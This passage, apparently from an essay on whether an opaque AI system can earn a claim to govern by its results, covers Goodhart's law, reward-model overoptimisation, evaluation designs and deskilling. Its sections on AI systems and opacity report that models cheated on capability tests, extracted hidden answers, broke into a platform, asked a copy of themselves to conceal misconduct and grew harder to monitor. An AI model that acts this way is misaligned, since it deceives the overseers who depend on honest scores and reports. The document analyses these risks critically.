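Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. That is fair, but some of it very probably was real. The share of patients who said in the survey that they had been seen within four hours rose from 69 to 77 per cent in two years, and hospitals had no control over those answers. The journalist Nicholas Timmins had no doubt that the targets worked, and in a passage quoted by the LSE, Bevan's university, he wrote that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The targets seem to have produced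 a real gain, an exaggerated account of it, and some terrible side effects.

An experiment in Texarkana, in the southern United States, failed more simply. Around 1970 private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and the schools agreed to pay according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied, correctly, that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. The test may have been a decent measure of what children knew before the deal, but it stopped being one once the contractors' pay depended on it.

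### AI systems and the scores they chase

The same thing happens to AI systems in training, where researchers can measure it more exactly. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model trained on people's ratings to predict how much they will like an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues tested how far a language model can be optimised against this proxy for what people want. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of human raters, trained proxy models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking how the gold model scored its answers.

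The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the language model went on getting better by the proxy. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), gives the formula for the curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in the gold score, $d$ is the distance between the trained model and the original (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and falls back to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, about 2.7 times as far out. If the peak is at a distance of 10, then at a distance of about 27 the trained model's gold score is no better than the original's. The 2024 paper found the same curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences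 without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial failures, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They thought later models might well be able to, and warned that their formulas could then stop working.

By 2026, some AI models were cheating on tests of their abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that runs such tests, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. It counts a run as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions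 to reveal the hidden tests.

The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range where the test is reliable |

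METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Two months later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

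These models were taking technical tests rather than running a province, and METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. The findings don't show that a budgeting system would tamper with its survey, but they do show that nobody can assume a capable system will raise a score only in the way its developers intended.

### Why opacity makes it worse

Bevan and Hood describe four things that may have happened when an organisation appears to have met its targets. In the province, where the score rose from 6.8 to 7.0, life may have improved in every respect, or it may have improved in the respects that the survey captures and got worse in the others. The system may also have changed people's answers without changing their lives, or someone may have altered the data. In a shorter article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they write that "neither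 government nor the public can distinguish" between these outcomes.

English inspectors could ask a manager why ambulances were queuing outside. Inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes also got a useful tip from an employee on almost every visit, according to research that Bevan and Hood cite. The province's system has no colleagues who could tip off an inspector, and if it gave written reasons, they could leave out what had really influenced it.

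Suppose the log records that the system moved the survey from November to June. It may have done so because November storms kept rural families from answering, or because people give higher scores in June. The move would improve the survey in the first case and make it useless in the second, but officials would see the same action and the same new score. If they could inspect the system's reasoning, they could check why it moved the survey. Otherwise they have to find out indirectly, for example by continuing to survey some randomly chosen people in November. Officials may therefore still be able to detect this kind of gaming without seeing the reasoning, as long as somebody suspects it.

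Gaming in many small steps is harder to catch. The system might move 1 per cent of every clinic's budget towards valleys where people's answers respond most to extra money. No single entry in the log would look odd. The shift might be a sensible way to help the people who benefit most, or it might favour people who are quick to say they are pleased.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating even though nobody can fully explain the model. METR knew what an honest solution looked like because its tasks came with rules and hidden tests. A defender of the province could cite this case to argue that cheating can be caught without a full explanation, but no one has a comparable description of an honest provincial budget.

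Finding little misbehaviour doesn't settle the matter either. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR writes that it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already given some grounds for this worry, as OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Sol's successor, Astra, is harder to monitor.

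Choosing a system by its results also favours systems that game the measure. Suppose the province tries out 100 opaque systems, of which 90 are honest and 10 game the survey. If 9 of the honest systems and 8 of the gaming ones reach 7.0, gaming systems make up 47 per cent of those that pass, though they were only 10 per cent of the candidates. A higher pass mark would probably raise their share further, because gaming a survey is easier than making a million people much happier. If officials could read the systems' reasoning, they could remove the gaming systems before comparing scores.

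Premise 3 therefore needs evidence beyond the score. A rise of 0.2 points is weaker evidence of better lives when an opaque system has trained on the score than when nobody had a reason to raise it.

### Several measures, changing measures and weaker optimisation

Using several measures helps most when their errors are independent. If the province averages four such measures of welfare, each with an error variance of 1, the variance of the average's error falls to 0.25. The highest-scoring of 1,000 budgets has an expected true value of about 2.9, up from 2.3 with one measure. But if a sunny June raises the answers on all four surveys, the errors move together and the benefit shrinks or disappears.

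Adding several measures together also turns them back into a single measure, as happened with the English star ratings. Correcting a known fault doesn't necessarily help either. Language models often learn to write longer answers because length tends to go with quality. In the 2024 paper on over-optimisation, a correction for length didn't cure the problem and might have made it worse. The province could instead set a minimum for each measure without adding them up. But hospitals above a minimum have a reason to let their performance slip towards it, and a system with other uses for the money would too.

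Changing the measures makes them harder to prepare for. Bevan and Hood suggest that governments publish how they assess performance but leave some details uncertain until afterwards, when they publish those too. Similarly, drivers may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on. This approach is less open, though the assembly could still debate the list of possible measures. It also makes it harder to compare results between years, and the province's whole claim depends on that comparison.

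Raising the target each year creates a different problem by discouraging people from far exceeding it. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a wise factory director aimed for 105 per cent of the plan and never 125.

Uncertainty about how an assessment works helps only while the people being assessed can't work out the details. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients over 23 years. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988, but Bevan and Hood think he would have kept his numbers below the threshold if he had known about the method. An AI system may be better than a doctor at working out what its assessors look for, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do this. Assessors can also hide some indicators from the system completely, but someone then has to guard them.

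The remaining option is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* traces extremal failures to "optimizing too hard", which takes a system outside the range of typical cases. The province could choose a budget at random from the top 100 instead of taking the top-scoring one. In the example with data faults, only about five of those 100 would be faulty, so the expected true value would be about 1.2, compared with 0 for the top-scoring budget. If there were no faults, this protection would give up about half of the possible gain, because the expected value would still be about 1.2, while the top-scoring budget would give 2.3.

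To know how much insurance to buy, the province would have to know how its measure fails. Gao and colleagues could see where the true score started to fall because they had a gold model to compare with. The province has no such model, so it would see only the survey score, which rises both before and after the true score peaks. It also can't calculate the peak in advance with any confidence, because researchers are still trying to work out how over-optimisation depends on the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) shows.

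Limiting the system weakens the claim that it does better than every feasible alternative, because an elected assembly could also pick a budget from a list of 100 good ones.

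## Gains that appear before the harms

Premise 3 also has to hold over time. Even with an honest survey that nobody games, the province could misjudge how its people are doing, because a budget can improve their lives until the review and make them worse afterwards.

### What a two-year review can miss

Some harms take years to appear. Suppose the invented province's system moves money from cancer screening to extra doctors. Patients notice the shorter waits at once, but a cancer that screening would have caught may take ten years to kill someone. Neither the two-year figures nor the accounts will show that death.

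Other gains come from using up what the province will need later. The system could improve services for two years by skipping bridge repairs, or by spending a reserve of 100 million euros at 50 million a year. The province would then face a bigger repair bill or have nothing saved for a flood. These losses already exist at the time of the review, so inspectors can find them by comparing the reserve and the bridges with their condition at the start. The survey will not reveal them, since hardly anyone considers the condition of bridges when rating their life.

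Discovering that a change is harmful doesn't help much if nobody can undo it. A province that closes a valley's school can reopen the building, but the families who left may not return. Suppose a plan is equally likely to raise life satisfaction by 0.3 points a year or to lower it by 0.2, and two years' experience reveals which. Over twenty years, the total gain averages 2.8 if the province can drop a harmful plan after those two years, but only 1.0 if it can't. If a neighbouring province is about to try the same plan, waiting two years for its results raises the average gain from an irreversible plan to 2.7, so the province should wait even though adopting the plan now would do more good than harm on average.

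### Adding up the years

Suppose that for five years a programme keeps mean life satisfaction 0.2 points higher than it would otherwise have been, and for the next twenty years keeps it 0.1 points lower. After two years, reviewers who add up the yearly differences find a gain of 0.4. Over all 25 years, the losses of 2.0 outweigh the gains of 1.0.

That verdict can change if the government discounts later effects, meaning that it counts them for less the later they come. With a yearly discount rate $r$, and each year's effect counted at the end of the year, the total is

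$$\sum_{t=1}^{5}\frac{0.2}{(1+r)^t}-\sum_{t=6}^{25}\frac{0.1}{(1+r)^t}$$

| Discount rate | Gains, years 1 to 5 | Losses, years 6 to 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 3.5 per cent | 0.90 | 1.20 | −0.29 |
| 10 per cent | 0.76 | 0.53 | +0.23 |

The programme breaks even at about 6.2 per cent. What happens to people is the same in every row of the table, so facts about their lives can't determine which row is right.

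Some reasons for discounting are factual. A harm twenty years away may never happen, but forecasters can allow for that by giving it a lower probability. Future people may also be richer, so an extra euro would do less for them. That justifies discounting euros, but not points of life satisfaction, which are supposed to measure how well people's lives are going whatever their income. The remaining reason is the view that a good year matters less simply because it comes later. At a 10 per cent discount rate, one person's bad year today counts as much as the bad years of nearly eleven people 25 years from now, some of whom haven't been born and will never have had the programme's gains. But a government that didn't discount at all might demand large sacrifices from people now to make life slightly better for many later generations. Choosing between these positions is a value judgement, and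 in a democracy one would expect the assembly to make it.

Developers can make it without noticing. If they reward a system only for its score after two years, later years have no weight, which is more extreme than discounting at 10 per cent. A steadier programme that adds 0.1 points in each of the 25 years scores 0.91 at that rate, against 0.23 for the original programme. At the two-year review, however, the steadier programme loses by 0.2 to 0.4.

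### Predicting late results from early ones

A government can't wait 25 years before deciding whether to keep a programme. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate outcome, an early result used to predict a later one they can't yet observe. Tumour size can stand in for survival, for instance, and test scores for adult earnings.

A surrogate can fail even when the reasoning behind it seems sound. Some people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors gave them drugs to suppress these beats in the hope of preventing sudden death. In the late 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by giving drugs or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. The treatment worked as measured by the surrogate. But NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide (8.3 per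 cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent).

In social policy the reversal can take years. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families in Tennessee who had applied to oversubscribed classes for four-year-olds, which offered places by random draw. In a smaller group tested at the end of the year, the children who had attended were ahead, but most of that lead had gone a year later. From third to sixth grade, the children who had been offered places scored lower on state tests than those who had not, with the largest gap in sixth grade, and they broke school rules more often.

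Nobody knows why the early gain in Tennessee reversed. Two of the researchers have wondered whether the lessons were too academic and put children off school, according to Brookings' *As many states look to expand pre-K programs*. Later schooling may also matter, since the third-grade results were positive for the 12 per cent of children who went on to better schools and teachers. And sixth-grade scores are only a surrogate for how children fare as adults. One study of Head Start, a federal preschool programme, found benefits in adulthood even though the gains in test scores had faded. A later analysis that followed the same people for longer found smaller benefits. So the Tennessee results are good evidence that an early gain can reverse, but they don't show that the children will be worse off as adults.

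Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, try to make such predictions more reliable by combining several early results. They need two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records who took part in a programme and what the early results were. The other consists of records that link the same early results to the late outcome, without necessarily showing who took part in anything. From these records they estimate the surrogate index, which is the late outcome one would expect for someone with given early results:

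$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early results and $X$ what researchers knew about the person beforehand. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The predicted long-term effect is the average for participants minus the average for everyone else. Suppose, in the records, each extra point in maths goes with 300 euros more in yearly adult earnings, and each extra point in reading with 200. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 3, the method predicts a gain of 4 × 300 + 3 × 200 = 1,800 euros a year.

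The prediction is right only under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, after researchers adjust for known differences, the participants don't differ from the others in ways that affect the results. Random assignment ensures this. *Surrogacy* means that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early results, and that no hidden factor influences both. This assumption fails if small classes also make children more confident, and confidence raises their earnings without raising their scores. *Comparability* means that the early results predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the records. Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets alone aren't enough to establish whether the assumptions are true.

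The method has worked well in some tests. In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues closely estimated the nine-year results at one site, Riverside, using only the first six quarters of data there and records from three other sites. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the method from *The Surrogate Index* more broadly, on nine long trials in development economics, and found that it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. If the method shrinks all effects towards zero, it will also understate late harms.

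Online platforms have more experience with this problem than governments do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 platforms largely agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. In one exception, Facebook took a random group of users and switched off some of the signals that push down clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

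A defender of the province could reasonably conclude that a two-year gain will probably last. However, a system that optimises early results makes it more likely that the gain won't last. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advert, which predict purchases as long as the adverts are informative, but not when clickbait attracts clicks without purchases. At the workshop, one participant described finding that people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60, and then sending everyone a notification every seven days. This is Goodhart's law again, and a system that searches through thousands of budgets has thousands of chances to find one that improves the early results without improving the later ones.

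Opacity makes the surrogacy assumption especially hard to defend, because the assumption is a claim about how a programme works. If officials don't know why the system chose a budget, they can't list the ways it might affect people later. Managers at a platform can adjust a forecast when they know that a change differs from earlier ones, but the province's officials may not know this. The system also keeps setting budgets after the review, and the effects of those budgets can't have passed through results the province measured earlier. Sigerson and colleagues list permanent changes of this kind as an unsolved problem and conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

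The province could train its system on a prediction of the long-term outcome instead of the two-year score. In a business experiment, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that choosing a policy by its predicted 18-month revenue (a surrogate index) worked well, while choosing it by the first months' revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. This change would make the system take more account of long-term effects, but only to the extent that the prediction was accurate.

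### Officials who lose the skill to govern

Delegation itself can also do slow damage, whatever the budgets contain. The most relevant evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for growths in the bowel. It compared examinations they did *without* AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The study covered only three months before and three months after the change and had no random assignment, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

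In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured slightly different things. Both are also uncertain enough to allow for a moderate loss of skill, though neither shows that such a loss is inevitable.

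Those doctors kept examining patients themselves, whereas the province's officials have stopped drawing up budgets. If a tenth of the finance staff leave every year, about 35 per cent of those who wrote budgets will remain after ten years, and the newcomers will have had little chance to learn. This loss is more serious than the many lost skills that people don't regret, such as long division, because anyone can check one calculator against another, but the province has no comparable check on a budget.

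A loss of skill also distorts the comparison on which the system's claim to govern depends. Suppose life satisfaction is 7.0 under the system but would have been 7.1 under the officials, so that on Arneson's view the system has no claim. After ten years without practice, it would be only 6.8 under the officials. The system now has the better claim, although it hasn't improved anyone's life. An instrumentalist can avoid this absurd result by comparing the whole future under each, starting from the day of delegation, and counting the lost skill among the system's effects, but the two-year figures can't support that comparison.

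### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process on a much larger scale. It argues that governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An official can refuse an order, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses its own revenue. If AI systems did most of this work and generated most of the revenue, a government would lose much of its practical reason to look after its citizens. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes suggest what could follow, because they tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less.

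This is relevant to premise 3 because the gains come before the harms. In the milder version of the scenario, crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, while elections continue but decide less and less. Life satisfaction scores would probably rise throughout. By the time people wanted their influence back, they might have no means of demanding it, which is why Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible".

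This is an argument about incentives, not a finding, and parts of it are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, since Norway found oil and stayed democratic. People might notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce each other, so companies enriched by AI would spend some of the money shaping law and opinion. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail.

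The scenario applies only weakly to a single province. A system that replaces a few dozen budget officials leaves the province as dependent as ever on its nurses, drivers and taxpayers. The concern grows if many governments delegate many functions at once. Separate reviews of each system would not detect this, because every system could pass while people's overall influence declined.

### Changing what people want

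The province's score can also rise because people come to want less. Suppose the system cuts evening buses. In the first year people complain and life satisfaction falls. Ten years later many inhabitants have never gone out by bus in the evening and don't miss it, so the score recovers even though the buses haven't come back. Sen's worry about people who learn to want little applies here, but in this case the system being evaluated by the survey would have caused them to want less.

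Every government influences what people want. Schools teach children to enjoy reading, and anti-smoking campaigns try to make people want to quit. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture largely shapes human preferences, but think we can still ask whether a particular change is good for people. A reasonable test is whether the government influenced people openly, in ways they could have examined and resisted, and whether they would approve of the influence if they knew about it. An anti-smoking poster easily passes this test. But an opaque system might have learned that lowering people's expectations of the bus service costs less than improving it, and people couldn't examine or resist that influence if they didn't know about it.

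No study has shown a government's AI system doing this, and preferences also change for many other reasons. The province could look for signs by asking residents concrete questions, such as how often they see friends in the evening. It could also compare lifelong residents with newcomers, whose expectations formed elsewhere. If both groups had the same services but the newcomers were much less satisfied, one possible explanation would be that lifelong residents had come to expect less, though moving can also make people unhappy.

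### A fair comparison with elected governments

Elected governments are short-sighted too. They may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and ministers can put off bridge repairs as easily as any AI system. A government facing an election in year four would like the programme that adds 0.2 points a year for five years, since it could campaign on a gain of 0.8 points. It would therefore be unfair to compare the province's system with an ideal assembly that plans 25 years ahead.

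A fair comparison would judge the AI system and the assembly over the same period and at the same discount rate, subtract whatever each had gained by drawing down reserves or putting off repairs, and use the assembly's actual record. The AI system could have an advantage because it doesn't need to win elections and its developers could train it on long-term forecasts. But they would have to build those forecasts from surrogate measures, which means assuming that those measures predict long-term results.

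The comparison should also include how people respond to the harm. Suppose voters notice the losses in years six to eight and elect a government that ends the programme. If the harmful effects stop at once, the undiscounted total is a gain of 0.7 (1.0 − 0.3) instead of a loss of 1.0. The province could do the same under an AI system, as long as its officials still knew how to write a budget and the damage was reversible. An assembly that wants this option has to preserve it from the start, because the harm will not yet be visible at the two-year review.

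Premise 3 therefore fails for the province as things stand. A rise from 6.8 to 7.0 may show that people's lives were better for two years, but it doesn't show that they will be better off under the system over the next twenty. Even voters who lived through the later losses might blame the wrong government, because they can't tell from a harm in year eight which decision caused it.

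## Showing that the system caused the gain

Premise 4 of the argument from results requires that the system caused the gain and that the public can know this, but the cause of a gain can be as hard to trace as the cause of a harm. Officials in the invented province can show that the score rose from 6.8 to 7.0. To show that the system caused the rise, they must compare 7.0 with the score the province would have had that year without the system. Evaluators call this unobserved score the *counterfactual*. If it is 6.9, the system caused half of the rise. If it is 7.1, the system made people worse off even though their scores rose.

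Any estimate of the results without the system has to specify how the province would have set its budget instead. It might have kept its old budget office, or let that office use the system as an adviser, and Arneson's test requires the system to do better than both. The comparison also has to assume equal funding. If the province spent an extra 40 million euros on clinics in the year it launched the system, we should assume the old office would have had the same extra 40 million.

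### Why a rise after adoption proves little

Life satisfaction may have been rising everywhere. If neighbouring provinces with no such system went from 6.7 to 6.85 over the same two years, the best guess is that this province would have gained 0.15 anyway, which leaves 0.05 to attribute to the system. Other policies can also distort the comparison. If this province has many pensioners, a national pension rise in those years would lift its score more than the scores of younger provinces, and the difference would look like an effect of the system.

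Chance also affects the result, because the province surveys only some of its people. If it interviews 1,000 each time and their answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is about 0.063 for each year's mean (2/√1000) and about 0.089 for the difference between the two years. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise then runs from 0.03 to 0.37. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but the true figure could be close to zero or nearly twice what officials announced.

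Regression to the mean is easier to miss. Results tend to return toward normal after an unusually bad year, and governments seldom hand their budget to a new system when things are going well. If the province usually scores 7.0 and adopted the system after a flood had pushed it down to 6.8, most of the recovery would have happened anyway. Even if only half of the shortfall disappears each year, the score reaches 6.9 after one year and 6.95 after two, which is three quarters of the rise. Publishing the scores for the ten years before adoption, not just the last, would let anyone check for this.

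### Finding something to compare with

The most reliable method is for the province to give the system a random half of its districts and leave the rest with the old office. Districts that were about to improve anyway are then equally likely to be in either group, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the system.

The comparison works only if the system's actions in its own districts don't affect the others, and they easily could. If it hires 200 nurses away from the comparison districts, life satisfaction might rise by 0.1 where it governs and fall by 0.1 where it doesn't. The measured gain would be 0.2, although the province as a whole had gained nothing.

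A government that plans to give every district the system can still introduce it in stages and compare the districts that have it with those still waiting. If officials draw lots for the order, the rollout is a randomised trial while some districts are waiting. If officials choose the order, evaluators must assume *parallel trends*, meaning that without the system the early districts would have changed by the same amount as the waiting ones. This assumption is doubtful if officials start with the districts where staff are keenest.

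Staggered introduction can also make a helpful system look harmful. Suppose the system adds 0.1 points in a district's first year and a total of 0.3 by its second. A district that joins late gains 0.1 in its first year, while a district that joined a year earlier gains another 0.2. An evaluator who uses the earlier district as the comparison gets an effect of −0.1, although the system helped both. Comparing new districts only with those still waiting for the system avoids this error. But once every district has the system, no comparison group remains, so this design is poorly suited to detecting harms that take ten years to appear.

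Sometimes a rule decides which districts get the system. If every district with a poverty rate of at least 20 per cent gets it, evaluators can use a *regression discontinuity* design, comparing districts at 20.5 per cent with districts at 19.5, which should otherwise be much alike. This assumes that nothing else changes at 20 per cent, such as eligibility for a national grant, and that districts can't manipulate their figures to qualify. The result applies only to districts near the cutoff, so it wouldn't show what the system does where the poverty rate is 5 per cent.

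When a province has already adopted the system everywhere, evaluators usually use a *synthetic control*, which is an average of other provinces, weighted to match the province's past scores. For example, if the province scored 6.8 before adoption, evaluators could match it by giving 60 per cent weight to a province that scored 7.0 and 40 per cent to one that scored 6.5. If those two provinces score 7.1 and 6.65 two years later, their weighted average is 6.92. If the province with the system then scores 7.0, the estimated effect of the system is 0.08, not the full gain of 0.2.

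The synthetic control is valid only if the match would have continued without the system and nothing else happened to this province alone. To see whether the gap of 0.08 could be due to chance, evaluators repeat the calculation for every other province as if it had adopted a system. If there are 19 others and none shows a gap as large, chance would put this province first about one time in 20. With only eight others, the lowest probability the test can give is one in nine, which is weak evidence however well the mixture fits.

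Researchers can use any of these designs without understanding the system, just as doctors can test a drug they can't explain. Supporters who run the trial have a good answer to critics of opacity on the narrow question of whether the system caused a gain.

### How many districts the province would need

Trial designers usually accept two risks. At 5 per cent significance, a system that does nothing has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have an effect. At 80 per cent power, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it was built for. If lots could assign individual people to the system or the old office, the number needed in each arm would be

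$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2^2}{0.2^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers, $\delta$ is the effect to detect, and the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two risks.

But a clinic or a bus route serves a whole district, so lots have to assign districts. People in one district share employers, weather and a clinic, and their answers resemble each other, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 people from all over the province. The intra-district correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. If $\rho$ is 0.02 and the province surveys $m = 100$ people in each district, the trial needs more people by a factor of

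$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+99\times 0.02 = 2.98$$

That makes about 4,680 people, or 47 districts, in each arm. A province of one million people would have to be divided into 94 districts of about 10,600 inhabitants each, which is possible but is a large number of districts.

Interviewing more people barely helps. With 1,000 interviews in each district the trial still needs 33 districts per arm, and with every inhabitant it needs 32, because the differences between districts remain however precisely anyone measures them. Looking for a smaller effect is worse. A gain of 0.1 would take nearly 190 districts per arm. (Surveying the same districts before the trial starts would bring these numbers down, by an amount that depends on how stable the scores are.)

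If the province has only 20 districts, a trial with ten in each arm can reliably detect only a gain of about 0.43 or more. If the true gain is 0.2, the trial has roughly a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. An estimate must reach about 0.30 to be significant, so a trial this small that finds a significant gain will exaggerate the true one by at least half. A government that runs many small pilots and announces only the successful ones will therefore overstate how much its systems help, even if it reports those results accurately.

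### Why nobody can randomise a national government

A country has only one national government, so nobody can compare its results with and without the system over the same period. The country could randomly assign half of its districts to the system. That would test how the system runs districts while people still control the taxes, the courts and the army and can step in when something goes wrong, but not how it would handle those national powers itself.

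Drawing lots among countries isn't possible either, both for political reasons and because there are too few countries. If a tenth of the variation in life satisfaction lies between countries, a simple comparison of final scores would need at least 157 countries in each arm (1,570 × 0.1), but the world has only about 200 in total. The remaining option is a synthetic control made from other countries, and few countries are alike enough for that to be convincing. The UAE could still learn something about particular services, such as passport renewal, by drawing lots for the order in which they move to AI agents, but the results wouldn't apply to government as a whole.

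A supporter of AI government can correctly reply that nobody has tested democracy in a randomised trial either. An instrumentalist who defends elections purely by their results relies on evidence that is just as hard to interpret. But a proceduralist has a reason for elections that holds even if an evaluation is inconclusive. The argument from results gives the AI system no such reason, so inconclusive evidence would leave its claim to govern unproven.

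### Bail decisions and dropout warnings

Researchers have evaluated a few public algorithms fairly carefully. The best known are older systems that predict what a person will do and leave the decision to an official, so they are only indirectly relevant to a system that sets budgets.

After an arrest, American judges decide whether to release the defendant until trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. The main difficulty was that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

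For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge 80. Because the court knows what all 90 did next, researchers can let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail, count the offences this would have prevented, and compare that with the number prevented by the strict judge's ten extra jailings. In one published simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

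Those large gains come from a simulation that assumes courts do what the algorithm recommends. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested what happens when real judges see risk scores. In a randomly selected part of the cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, they gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, which contains three risk scores and a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls this, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. In early results from about 1,900 cases, seeing the assessment made little difference to judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

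Judges may be bad at using good advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. This is probably the best evidence in the field for letting a system decide alone.

By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 2024 analysis of the Dane County trial, found that the formula's recommendations didn't make judges' decisions more accurate and that the formula alone would have been less accurate than the judges. Without the score, judges chose release on a signature in about 75 per cent of cases, including 21 per cent in which the formula would have recommended cash bail. No arm of the trial let the formula decide by itself, but the researchers had its recommendation for every case,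 so they could calculate limits on how well it would have done.

These findings needn't contradict each other. The Dane County tool is a short points formula, the New York algorithm searched for patterns in a very large set of cases, and the studies count mistakes differently. But a government that wants to remove the judge can't rely on results for a different algorithm used in another court.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts about the pupil. Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated almost a decade of these scores and found that they sorted pupils accurately by risk, but raised graduation rates by a few per cent at most and possibly not at all. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, the state never told schools how to act on the scores and didn't systematically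 record what the schools did. So nobody can tell whether the schools ignored the scores or tried things that didn't work.

*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), however, cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Their programme paired the warnings with a procedure for choosing help and following it up. This may well explain the difference in results, though the two studies also measured different outcomes over different periods.

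Even with accurate warnings about who may drop out, a school can't tell whom to help. Extra lessons might cut one pupil's risk of dropping out from 90 to 88 per cent and another's from 40 to 25. If the school helps the pupil at the highest risk, it gets a reduction of 2 percentage points instead of 15. To choose well, it needs to know how much the lessons would lower each pupil's risk, and a record of who dropped out in the past doesn't contain that.

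The province has removed one of these difficulties, since no judge or teacher intervenes between its system and the result. The other remains, because a system that predicts perfectly which valleys will have unhappy residents next year may still be unable to predict whether a clinic or a bus route would make those residents happier.

### Time saved, by civil servants' own estimate

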